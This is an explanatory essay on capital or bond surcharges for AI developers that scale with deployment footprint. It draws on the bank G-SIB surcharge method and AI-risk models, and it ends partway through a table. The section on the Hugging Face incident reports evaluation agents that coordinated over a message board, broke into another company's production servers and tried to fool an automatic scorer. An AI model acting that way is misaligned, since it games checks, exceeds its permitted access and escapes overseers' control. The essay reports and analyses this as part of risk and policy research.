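# Systemic-importance surcharges on developers of widely deployed AI models

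## Why one widely deployed model is a shared risk

A systemic-importance surcharge is an extra financial requirement on a firm whose failure would do unusual damage to people outside it. Regulators already impose one on the world's largest banks, which must fund themselves with more of their owners' money than smaller banks do. Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 come close to applying the idea to AI developers. Under such a surcharge, a developer would have to hold more capital or post a larger bond as the economy came to rely more on its model.

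The case for the surcharge starts with the fact that every running copy, or instance, of a model uses the same weights. These are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to any input. A hospital and a bank that use the same model give it different instructions, documents and permissions, but a mistake that training left in the weights is present in both instances. Many customers also use the model on servers that the developer controls, so when the developer installs a new version there, they can all receive it at about the same time.

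### A thousand faults, or one fault a thousand times

Suppose a thousand businesses each run one AI system, and each system has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that costs $10,000. On average, ten systems fail each day and the losses total $100,000.

If a thousand businesses each run an AI system with a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and each failure costs $10,000, the average loss is $100,000 a day. If the systems fail independently, more than twenty fail on fewer than one day in 500, so a common fund of $200,000 would nearly always cover the day's losses. If all the businesses instead run the same model, with one fault that appears either everywhere or nowhere, they lose nothing on 99 days in a hundred and $10 million on the other. The average loss is still $100,000 a day, but the fund covers only a fiftieth of the loss when the fault appears.

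Most real cases lie between these two. If *n* copies each fail with probability *p*, the variance of the number of failures is *n p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) ρ], where ρ is the correlation between any two copies' failures (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical). In the example, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 3 failures when ρ is 0 and about 99 when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 32. Adding copies then does little to reduce the spread in the *share* that fail, which approaches the square root of ρ *p* (1 − *p*). With ρ at 0.1, that share varies almost as much for a million copies as for a thousand.

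Economists call an event that strikes many at once in this way a common shock. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board but write in their own names, apply the idea to AI. They argue that financial stability rests on the premise that one institution's trouble is mostly its own, so that the others can absorb it, and that a fleet of agents built on one model breaks this premise because part of the expected loss in the worst cases remains however large the fleet grows. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. They call fitting the theory to data from real deployments the central open problem, so the value of ρ for any actual model is unknown.

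### Defects, attacks and dispositions

Copies of a model can fail together by accident. For example, if an update causes the model to misread a unit of measurement, every instance that encounters the unit will misread it. The timing of such an accident is unrelated to how many people it will hurt. But because the developer controls the model centrally, it can also withdraw the update everywhere once someone notices the error.

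An attack is worse because someone chooses to carry it out, and wide deployment can make that choice profitable. Suppose a criminal must spend $1 million to find an input that defeats the model's safeguards, and can then steal $100 through each copy. The attack would lose money against a thousand copies but bring in $10 million against a hundred thousand. Nagaraj and Lee make the general point that a popular model becomes an attractive target when the potential gain grows with the number of copies and the cost of the attack does not. Wide deployment then raises the probability of harm as well as its size.

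The remaining cause is a harmful disposition, a tendency that training has put into the model's weights and that certain circumstances trigger. It can cause harm without a malfunction or an outside attack. Unlike in the other cases, instances may also respond to one another. If each agent that misbehaves draws in 0.9 others on average, ten agents that start on their own become a hundred in total. Nagaraj and Lee treat this kind of harm as a "fixed point", the level at which the number of agents taking part equals the number that this participation would induce. Adding up the risks of separate agents therefore underestimates the total risk.

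### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The break-in happened during a test of the agents' ability to exploit security flaws, not in a customer's deployment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the main model involved was a research prototype it did not intend to release. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on its products.

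The fullest account of the agents' conduct is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in all. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the attacking agents were instances of the research prototype, and around 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

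The agents were mostly trying to get a passing score. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, and METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on a search for solutions to copy. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because OpenAI also describes agents that already had the answer and carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. That belief was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

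Instances of the model mostly acted alike in similar circumstances. The seven hundred agents that joined the attack were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands, but most of the agents took no part in the message board where the attack took shape. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined. Identical weights did not produce identical conduct, since some agents refused, and OpenAI quotes several that judged the activity unethical.

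It is hard to tell how much of this came from the weights and how much from the messages, since the agents were urging one another on. METR's inquiry has a further weakness, which METR discusses at length. It had far too much material to read, so it gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The count of agents on the board is fairly reliable because it rests largely on a plain text search, but the account of their motives is less reliable.

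The incident also doesn't give a failure rate for models in ordinary use. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of evaluation, and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This is the company's own measurement, but it is good reason to think that ρ depends on much besides the weights. Some of the common exposure therefore lies in the surrounding software, which ChatGPT's users also share.

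### Capital, bonds, insurance and surcharges

Four financial tools come up constantly in this debate, and people often run them together.

Capital is a firm's own funds, meaning its assets minus its debts. A developer with $30 billion of assets and $10 billion of debts has $20 billion of capital. If a court orders it to pay $5 billion, its capital absorbs the loss, falling to $15 billion, and its lenders still get their money back. Capital finances the firm and need not be held as cash; this developer may have spent all of it on chips and data centres.

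With a bond the money does stand apart. The developer pledges a sum, or a guarantee from a bank, and forfeits it if a stated harm occurs. A bond secures payment, because the sum is there even when the developer has run through everything else. (A catastrophe bond is a different thing, a security whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens.)

Insurance spreads losses by using premiums from many policyholders to pay the few who suffer harm, which works best when policyholders do not all suffer harm at the same time. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from the next round of business policies because they consider the risks too broad and obscure to price correctly.

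A surcharge is meant to put a price on the harm that a firm's failure would do to others. It is added to a basic capital or bond requirement and grows with that harm. If every developer had to post $1 billion, plus $500 million for each ten million users, the amount tied to users would be the surcharge. Reliance could instead be measured by the number of business customers, running agents or critical services that depend on the model, and any of these is a measure of the model's deployment footprint.

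### Why the law of damages leaves a gap

A developer that harms people may already have to pay them damages. The case for a further requirement rests on limited liability, which Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* defines as the rule that a shareholder can lose no more than the amount invested. A firm that cannot pay the full damages it owes is "judgment-proof". Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that when an AI firm is judgment-proof, victims go without part of their compensation, and the firm has too little reason to prevent the harm because its liability is limited to what it can pay.

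Suppose a developer has $20 billion of assets, no debts and ten million customers, and faces a 1% chance this year of a fault that would cost each customer $10,000, or $100 billion in total. If the fault occurs, the owners lose their $20 billion and the customers bear the other $80 billion. A safety measure costing $300 million would halve the chance to 0.5%. It would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, well over its cost. But it would reduce the owners' expected loss by only $100 million, from $200 million to $100 million, so owners who look only at the money will turn it down. Damage to the firm's reputation would not add to their loss, because bankruptcy would already have wiped out whatever that reputation was worth to them.

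The same figures show why a requirement might rise with deployment. The safety measure becomes worth its price to society at six million customers. The most the owners can lose stops growing at two million customers, when damages reach $20 billion, but the possible harm keeps growing with each additional customer. The owners would need $60 billion at stake for the measure to be worth its price to them. Whether any developer could raise that much is a separate question.

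### Who should post the stake

If the requirement fell on the businesses that deploy the model, each would cover only the small risk from its own instances, and nobody would cover the risk that all the instances fail together. In the earlier example, an insurer that backed a thousand such stakes as if they were unrelated would hold $200,000 and owe $10 million if they all failed at once. Deployers can also do little about the cause. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, complains that developers use their contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can hardly test or fix the underlying model.

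The point about control is sound, although the description of the market comes from a campaign group. Only the developer decides what goes into the weights and when to release an update, and it is better placed than any single customer to know how many others use the model. The shared part of the risk is therefore the developer's responsibility. Deployers control the permissions they grant and the checks they run, so there is a decent case for leaving them liable for their own carelessness.

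### No such surcharge yet

As of late November 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have adopted a capital or bond surcharge that rises with an AI model's deployment. The European Union's AI Act supervises the most far-reaching models but imposes no such surcharge. In the United States, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a briefing from the law firm Baker McKenzie. Tam also describes bills before Congress that would introduce audits, testing before release and powers to shut systems down, but none has become law. On 18 November, California published further recommendations, which Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) summarises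 as safety standards, continuing oversight and emergency response.

Financial regulators have seen the likeness to their own field. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, the international body that publishes the list of banks subject to the existing surcharge. ChannelNews' *La stabilité du système financier mondial est menacé par l'IA* reports on his letter to the G20 countries, in which he warned that the financial system depends on too few technology companies and that most jurisdictions still lack the protocols they need for advanced models. A New York State Senate bill on frontier models names the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, as the responsible department. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one with yearly revenue above $500 million. Under this single threshold, a company with $600 million in revenue is classed the same as one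 with $60 billion, and the definition doesn't depend on how many people rely on a developer's models.

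## How the capital surcharge on the largest banks works

A chance of failure that regulators would accept in a small bank may be too high in a large one, because the large bank's failure would hurt far more people. *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, the 2015 white paper in which the US Federal Reserve justified its version of the surcharge, starts from this reasoning. It adds two lesser reasons. The surcharge gives banks an incentive to shrink, because they must hold more capital as they become more important, and it can offset the cheap borrowing that large banks get when lenders expect a government rescue.

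The international version comes from the Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and bank supervisors. Each large bank gets a score for its importance to the world's financial system. A bank that scores high enough is a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, and its score determines its surcharge.

### From market share to score

The score is an average of the bank's market shares in five categories, each of which counts for a fifth:

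- Size: the bank's total exposures, such as loans and commitments to lend.
- Interconnectedness: its dealings with other financial institutions.
- Substitutability: how hard it would be for others to take over its services, such as payments.
- Complexity: for example, its holdings of assets that are difficult to value.
- Cross-jurisdictional activity: its claims and debts across borders.

Most categories combine several indicators. Cross-border claims and cross-border liabilities, for instance, each carry 10% of the total weight, according to BBVA Research (2015). The US rule uses twelve indicators, while the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) mentions thirteen.

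Under the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a bank divides its own amount for each indicator by the total for the world's large banks, then multiplies the result by the indicator's weight and by 10,000. A bank with 2.5% of all exposures gets 0.025 × 0.20 × 10,000 = 50 points for size. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains that, without a cap on substitutability, a bank that was the only one in the sample would score 10,000 points. The US rule caps that category at 100 points instead of 2,000, so the highest possible score is 8,100. Outsiders can check the results because the Basel Committee (2025) publishes the world totals and the individual banks' figures.

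A bank becomes a G-SIB at 130 points. The totals cover the 75 largest banks and any others in that year's sample, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015). With exactly 75 banks, the average score before the cap would be about 133, so the cut-off is close to the average for the world's biggest banks. Because the score depends on shares, no bank's score would change if all of them doubled in size.

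### From score to dollars

OKdiario's *Santander gana peso en la banca mundial* (2026) reports that Santander, the Spanish bank, scored 208 points on its figures for the end of 2025. Before weighting, it scored 493 for cross-border activity, 178 for size and 166 for complexity. The overall score is the average of five category scores, so the other two must total about 203. Santander has nearly 5% of the sample's cross-border business but less than 2% of its exposures. If its cross-border share matched its share of exposures, it would score about 145 and only just make the list.

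Scores from 130 to 229 carry a surcharge of 1% of risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's assets adjusted so that a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond of the same value. If Santander had $700 billion of them (a round figure for illustration), its surcharge would be $7 billion. The bank must meet it with common equity, which is mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Moving from 229 points to 230 would raise the rate to 1.5% and the surcharge by $3.5 billion, to $10.5 billion. Spain also sets a domestic buffer for Santander, 1.25% for 2027, and the bank must meet whichever of the two is higher.

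Under the US rule, a bank that doesn't hold enough capital to meet the surcharge can stay open, but it faces limits on its dividends and discretionary bonuses until it has rebuilt its capital.

The Financial Stability Board, or FSB, published the current list on 25 November 2026. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) reproduces it in full, with 29 banks in four of the five "buckets":

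| Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Santander, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that only two banks' surcharges changed. BNP Paribas's rose from 1.5% to 2%, and the bank has until 1 January 2028 to comply. The Japanese bank MUFG's fell from 1.5% to 1%, and it can normally use the lower rate at once unless its national regulator delays the change.

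The Basel Committee included an empty top bucket to discourage the biggest banks from growing further. Moving into it would add a full percentage point to a bank's surcharge, while each lower step adds half a point. For a bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the full point would mean another $15 billion of capital. Under the US rule, a bank that kept growing would owe another percentage point for every further 100 points of score.

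### Why the percentage follows the logarithm of harm

The score ranks banks by importance, but it doesn't determine how much extra capital a given score should require. For that, regulators use the expected-impact method. Expected harm is the probability that a bank fails multiplied by the harm its failure would do to others. The method sets the surcharge so that this product is the same for a G-SIB as for a reference bank, one that is large but not quite a G-SIB:

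*p*(G-SIB) × *H*(G-SIB) = *p*(reference) × *H*(reference)

Suppose the reference bank has a 1% chance of failing in a year and its failure would do $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. For the same expected harm, a bank whose failure would do $200 billion of harm must have a 0.5% chance of failing. Regulators then have to work out how much extra capital would halve the chance of failure.

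The Federal Reserve estimated this from the record of the 50 largest US banks between 1987 and 2014. It expressed each bank's profit or loss over four quarters as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, took the worst 5% of results and fitted a curve to them:

*y* = 2.18 ln(*x*) − 4.36

Here *x* is the percentage of results at least as bad as *y*. When *x* is 1, *y* is −4.36, so about 1% of results were losses of 4.36% or more. When *x* is 0.5, *y* is −5.87. A bank that can survive all but the worst 1% of years therefore needs another 1.51 percentage points of capital to survive all but the worst 0.5%. Another 1.51 points would halve the chance of failure again, to 0.25%.

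Putting this relation into the first equation gives the surcharge, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

surcharge = 2.18 × ln(*H*(G-SIB) / *H*(reference))

The surcharge is 2.18 × 0.693, or 1.51%, when harm doubles, and 3.02% when it quadruples. Each doubling of harm adds 1.51 percentage points because each equal addition of capital cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion. The surcharge does not depend on the basic capital requirement or the level of capital at which a bank collapses.

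The surcharge in dollars rises faster than the percentage, because a bank whose failure would do more harm is usually also bigger. On $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a 1.51% surcharge is about $15 billion. A bank with twice those assets, whose failure would do twice the harm, would need 3.02% of $2 trillion, or about $60 billion.

Both sums are far smaller than the harm a failure would cause. The bank in the example holds an extra $15 billion against a failure that would cost others $200 billion. The surcharge makes the failure less likely, but if the bank fails anyway, its own losses will have used up the extra capital, leaving none to compensate anyone else.

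### The second US method

The eight American G-SIBs must calculate their surcharge in two ways and apply the higher result. Method 1 is essentially the Basel calculation. Method 2 replaces substitutability with the bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed for short periods from other institutions and investors. If these lenders withdraw their money quickly in a panic, the bank must sell assets in a hurry, which pushes down the prices of similar assets held by others.

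Method 2 also roughly doubles the points for the other four categories and divides by fixed world totals, the averages for 2012 and 2013. The Federal Reserve fixed the totals so that banks could predict their scores. The surcharge under method 2 rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points of score, with no upper limit. In the white paper's estimates, JPMorgan scored 473 points under method 1, for a surcharge of 2.5%, and 857 under method 2, for a surcharge of 4.5%. On $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the difference would be $20 billion in required capital.

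These rates do not follow the logarithm. The white paper's reference bank scores 100 under method 2, and it assumes that a bank with twice the score would do twice the harm, which gives the following comparison:

| Method 2 score | Harm relative to reference bank | Surcharge from the formula | Surcharge under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 times | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 400 | 4 times | 3.0% | 2.0% |
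| 800 | 8 times | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| 1,600 | 16 times | 6.0% | 8.0% |

The Federal Reserve wanted steps of equal width partly for simplicity. It also had little confidence in the far end of the curve, because there were few observations there, government rescues had prevented some of the worst losses, and failed banks had dropped out of the data. Finally, it thought harm probably grows faster than the score, so a strict logarithm would undercharge the largest banks.

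The choice of reference bank affects the surcharge more than the slope of the curve does. If the reference is a hypothetical bank exactly at the cut-off, JPMorgan's method 1 surcharge ranges from 2.5% to 3.2% as the slope varies within its statistical margin, from 1.9 to 2.4. If the reference is a bank with $50 billion in assets, the surcharge ranges from 9.6% to 12.4%. The Federal Reserve considered both references and chose the hypothetical bank.

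Banks have criticized the rest of the calibration. The Clearing House, a trade body for large banks, objects in *TCH Publishes Research Note on the Methodology* (2016) that regulators assumed the harm of each bank's failure to be proportional to the bank's characteristics rather than estimating it. It also found the fitted curve very sensitive to the number of banks included. An opinion article in American Banker, written from the banks' side, gives the example of First City Bancorp of Texas, whose losses help to set the surcharge of banks many times its size. First City, an $11.2 billion bank, failed in the late 1980s after lending heavily to energy and farming businesses.

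Another objection uses the Federal Reserve's own equation. G-SIBs must now also issue debt that regulators can write off or turn into shares when the bank is close to failing. The Financial Services Forum (2025), a lobby for the largest US banks, assumes that this cuts the probability of failure by 30% and the cost of failure by 10%. Expected harm would then be 63% of what it was (0.7 × 0.9), which would lower the surcharge by about one percentage point on the 2015 curve. The logic is sound, but the size of the reduction depends on the two assumed percentages.

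Without an estimate of harm, surcharges could equally be too low. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit group founded after the 2008 crisis to promote the public interest in financial markets, argues that they are, citing the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The US government judged the bank dangerous enough to protect even its uninsured depositors, although by the group's estimate it would have scored only about 19 points. Lowering the reference score from 130 to 19 would add about 4.2 percentage points to every bank's formula surcharge under method 1. But the government's decision is shaky evidence that a bank with such a low score is dangerous on its own. The government protected depositors at Signature Bank at the same time, so it may have feared a run on many banks more than the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

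### Did the banks grow more dangerous, or did the economy grow?

If the bank with 2.5% of the world's exposures and all its rivals doubled in size, its size score would stay at 50 points under method 1 but rise from 100 to 200 under method 2, because the method 2 formula still uses the world total from 2012 and 2013. The Federal Reserve anticipated this in 2015 and promised to review the numbers periodically.

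In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed dividing the method 2 coefficients, the fixed multipliers that turn a bank's figures into points, by 1.2 and then adjusting them every year for growth in nominal GDP (economic output before adjusting for inflation). Several indicators would become averages over the year, so that a bank gains less by trimming its figures at the end of December. Surcharge rates would also rise in smaller steps, so that crossing a threshold changes a bank's surcharge by less.

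The proposal would also stop banks from lowering the funding part of their score by taking on more risky assets. They can do this now because Method 2 divides a bank's short-term wholesale funding by its risk-weighted assets. The new measure would use only the dollar amount of the funding.

The large banks consider the one-time correction too small. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, a note published by the Financial Services Forum, put growth in the nominal economy since 2012 at 91%, against a correction of 20%. They calculate the average US surcharge as follows:

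| Calculation | Average surcharge |
|---|---|
| Current US rule | 2.7% |
| March 2026 proposal | 2.3% |
| Full adjustment for GDP growth | 1.7% |
| Basel standard (method 1) | 1.4% |

They are right that the fixed totals raise scores without any change in a bank's relative importance. But their remedy may go too far by their own standard, market share. They say that if a bank had kept a constant share of the world market, its size score would have risen by 29% under method 2. If that figure covers the same years as the 91%, dividing by 1.91 would leave the bank's size score about a third lower than it started, with its market share unchanged. Size is only one of the indicators, so the effect on the whole score could differ.

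Better Markets opposes any one-time cut. It cites Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who told Congress in June 2026 that measuring growth only from 2019 was a compromise to win the support of other board members. She said going back to 2015 would have lowered capital to a level that made some of them uncomfortable. So the board chose the starting year partly for the result it gave, though that doesn't make 1.2 the wrong number.

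Better Markets also objects to automatic indexing because it would reduce scores fastest in a boom, when banks are expanding and taking on more risk. US law requires the Federal Reserve to seek capital requirements that increase in good times and decrease in bad ones. The Federal Reserve has a separate buffer for this purpose but has never raised it above zero. Better Markets would therefore accept indexing only up to 2% a year. But growth of 91% since 2012 is about 5% a year, so under that limit scores would still rise with the economy, though more slowly. Raising the separate buffer in booms would address the risk more directly than letting importance scores drift upward.

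Both sides support the averaging, the smaller steps and the new funding measure, and Better Markets wants the Federal Reserve to adopt them immediately. The comment period closed on 18 June 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the 2015 method still applies.

### Surcharges for firms that are not banks

In *Mitigating Too Big to Fail*, Federal Reserve economists Passmore and Faherty (2024) applied the expected-impact method to a wider range of firms, covering 224 publicly traded financial companies that included card networks, insurers and fund managers. Many of these firms do not report the figures used in a G-SIB score, so the economists inferred harm from share prices. They estimated how much worse the stock market's bad weeks become when a given firm is in distress, and scaled the result by the firm's market value. They used the firm's share of the total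 as a proxy for the harm its failure would do. For the link between losses and failure, they relied on *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge* (Jiron, Passmore and Werman, 2021), which had replaced the Federal Reserve's curve with a different statistical model of extreme losses.

For 2022, the method gave 24 firms a surcharge above zero. Bank of America had the highest at 7.59%, followed by JPMorgan at 7.38%, Visa at 5.35% and Mastercard at 4.39%. PayPal's surcharge was 2.88%, and the fund manager BlackRock's was 2.55%. Visa and Mastercard had positive surcharges in every year from 2015 to 2022.

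The levels are not reliable, and Passmore and Faherty warn against taking them literally. Citigroup's surcharge was 1.34%, a quarter of Visa's, although Citigroup is in the second-highest occupied bucket of the FSB's list. The method measures how share prices move together, which may have little to do with how shops and their customers would be affected if a card network stopped working. Still, the calculation can produce a surcharge for a firm that takes no deposits, as long as someone can estimate the harm of its failure.

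Passmore and Faherty note in a footnote that they could have extended the exercise beyond finance, but that the argument for a capital surcharge may not make sense for non-financial firms, which typically borrow much less. A bank with $8 of its own funds for every $100 of assets can absorb a quarter more in losses if it adds $2. A company with $80 for every $100 gains very little from another $2, and if it fails, a shortage of capital is less likely to be the reason.

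## The case for charging AI developers by deployment footprint

A developer earns money from every new customer, but once its possible damages exceed its assets, it stops bearing the harm that each new customer adds. In the earlier example, each customer adds $100 a year in expected harm (a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss), and the developer's $20 billion in assets can cover damages to only two million customers. Beyond that point, it will take on a customer who brings in $40 a year in profit, even though that customer adds $100 in expected harm.

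A charge of $100 a year would stop this sale unless the customer would pay at least $60 more for the service. A bond of $10,000 per customer would have roughly the same effect, since the developer would expect to forfeit 1% of it, or $100, each year. Existing customers also have a reason to want such a charge, because each new customer would claim part of the same $20 billion after a fault. If the number of customers grew from ten million to eleven million, the amount each would recover would fall from $2,000 to about $1,820.

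Customers choose to use the model and could ask for a discount if they thought it risky, but a hospital's patients don't sign the contract, and the hospital can't inspect the weights or count how many others rely on them. Even well-informed customers may put one another at risk, because a model with more users is a more tempting target for attackers.

### Why each new user can raise the risk for the rest

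Nagaraj and Lee derive this effect from the choices of a single attacker. Suppose *K* agents share a model, and a successful attack costs each of them *M*. The attacker values each unit of harm at λ, whether as stolen money or as disruption for its own sake. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* is then worth λ*MKp* to the attacker. The effort costs κ*p*²/2, so each further percentage point of probability costs more than the last. The attacker stops when another point would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at

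*p* = λ*MK*/κ

up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the number of agents doubles the chance of a successful attack.

In their illustrative figures, λ*M* is 1 and κ is 2,000. They measure harm by the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of cases, counting the loss from a successful attack as 1 and adding 0.15 for ordinary losses. Their formula gives these results:

| Agents sharing the model | Chance of a successful attack | Loss per agent in the worst 5% of cases | Total loss in those cases |
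|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 0.35 | 7 |
| 60 | 3% | 0.75 | 45 |
| 100 | 5% | 1.15 | 115 |
| 200 | 10% | 1.15 | 230 |

When the fleet grows from 20 agents to 100, a fivefold increase, the total loss grows about sixteenfold. Beyond 100 agents, the loss per agent stops rising because successful attacks already account for all of the worst 5% of cases.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a capital or containment charge that ignores the size of the deployment understates the risk. They call for caps on reliance on any one model and a charge that rises with the concentration of that reliance. They compare this charge to the G-SIB surcharge, though elsewhere in the same work they deny that capital has an AI analogue. They don't specify a rate or who should pay. Because they argue that the added harm arises when another business starts relying on the model, their argument could support charging that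 business as easily as the developer.

The result holds for attacks but not for accidents. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an accident's probability does not depend on the number of users, so the loss per agent stays constant as the fleet grows, and a flat rate per agent would be enough. Even for attacks, the result requires the prize to grow faster than the attacker's costs. If a developer doubles its customers and its better security also doubles the attacker's costs, the chance of a successful attack doesn't change. This is possible because large developers can afford better security than small ones. Nobody has measured the attacker's costs, and Nagaraj and Lee call this the most serious gap in this part of their theory.

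They do give a reason to doubt that a developer will voluntarily spend enough on security. Suppose each unit of risk a developer removes from its own systems also removes a tenth of a unit from each of 20 customers. The total benefit is three units (one for the developer and two for the customers), but the developer counts only its own. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, it therefore chooses a third of the prevention that would be best for everyone. With 40 customers, the total benefit is five units and the developer chooses a fifth.

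Meetings and voluntary pledges would not close this gap, because in the model each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Nagaraj and Lee would require a minimum level of prevention that rises with the firm's reach. In their simulation of 200 connected firms, that rule cut expected harm by 39%. The simulation uses invented figures and assumes that firms cannot pay one another for safety. A developer's customers can pay it for safety, so the real gap should be smaller wherever customers can judge how safe a model is.

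### From safety budgets to a special tier

The idea of borrowing from bank capital rules goes back at least to 2023, when Vipra and Korinek suggested in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that regulators could require "proportional investments in safety research" from leading developers, much as large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks. Vipra and Korinek expected a few suppliers to dominate the market for the most capable models, because models are expensive to train and cheap to run. An error in a leading model could then bring an industry to a halt.

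They set no amount. Research spending also differs from capital because a developer can't use money it has already spent to compensate anyone. But research may lower the chance of harm directly, while capital can do so only by changing the developer's incentives.

Vipra and Korinek also saw an advantage in concentration. A developer with few rivals is under less pressure to release models early and neglect safety research. A large market share might therefore make a failure less likely but more harmful, and a charge based only on footprint would not account for the lower likelihood.

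*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) takes up the 2023 suggestion. It applies the common-shock argument to society as a whole, and argues that institutions that rely on a few similar models no longer fail for unrelated reasons. It proposes support for new competitors and obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance, modelled on the G-SIB rules. The paper offers this as a direction for policy and gives no formula.

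*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes the most detailed scheme. It would create a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" for laboratories whose failure or compromise would damage the wider AI sector. A laboratory could qualify through the capability of its models, its concentration of computing power or the number of systems built on its work. Mehta sets no numerical cut-off for these criteria. Mehta considers the closest precedent to be the EU AI Act's category for models with systemic risk, which includes reach among its criteria.

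For individual models the scheme has a formula, called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model, counted in elementary calculations. *A* is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the sector. *R* is its reach, also from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

Mehta's worked example is "Model X", a hypothetical research agent that a laboratory uses internally. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Mehta sets its autonomy at 0.70, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but can't deploy code by itself. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems, so its reach is 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵.

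However, the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so Mehta allows for error by using the highest plausible values, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. These raise the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts Model X in the example's strictest tier, starting at 5 × 10²⁵. Model X is in that tier because of the incomplete disclosure, which gives laboratories a reason to reveal more.

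Two further measures determine what the laboratory must do. Testers have spent 1,680 hours trying to make Model X misbehave, but the scheme discounts hours by testers who lack independence or full access to the model. The laboratory's own staff worked 1,200 hours, which count as 360. A national safety institute worked 80 hours with limited access, which count as 32. With an outside contractor's hours, the total is 588, short of the required 1,000. Model X also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the 0.75 required for the strictest tier.

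The laboratory must then cut the model off from all outside systems except those on an approved list, and suspend the model's access to the software pipeline until an independent audit. It may not give the model new users or tools, and it must commission an independent evaluation. These requirements, the scheme's "buffers", cost money, but none of them creates a fund that could pay victims. Fully independent testers with full access would need 412 hours to make up the missing 412 hours. At an assumed $300 an hour, this would cost about $124,000, a very small expense for a laboratory with a frontier model. The freeze on new users and tools would cost it far more.

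Mehta limits the scheme to systems that developers use internally. Developers often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, but the law mostly takes effect at release. Starting with internal systems also avoids regulating public products twice. The Hugging Face incident supports this choice, since most of the attacking agents were instances of an unreleased prototype. The incident also shows that reach is hard to score in advance. A model under test in a closed environment should have a reach close to zero, but these agents got into another company's production servers. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for any highly capable model, which would help if the minimum were high enough.

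Limiting the scheme to internal systems also leaves out most of the deployment a footprint surcharge is meant to price. If Model X went on sale and became the world's most widely deployed model, its reach would rise from 0.15 to 1, and its ECAR would rise nearly sevenfold, from 3.15 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶. Mehta leaves public releases to a second phase.

### Five measures of footprint

A monetary surcharge would require scoring each developer's importance, as the bank rule does for banks. The table below translates the five bank categories into AI measures. In the first row, a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of one.

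| Bank category | AI measure | Figures that exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Tokens processed, users, business customers | Developers' billing and account records; outside estimates of market share | Audited totals on one definition; counts for models that customers download and run themselves |
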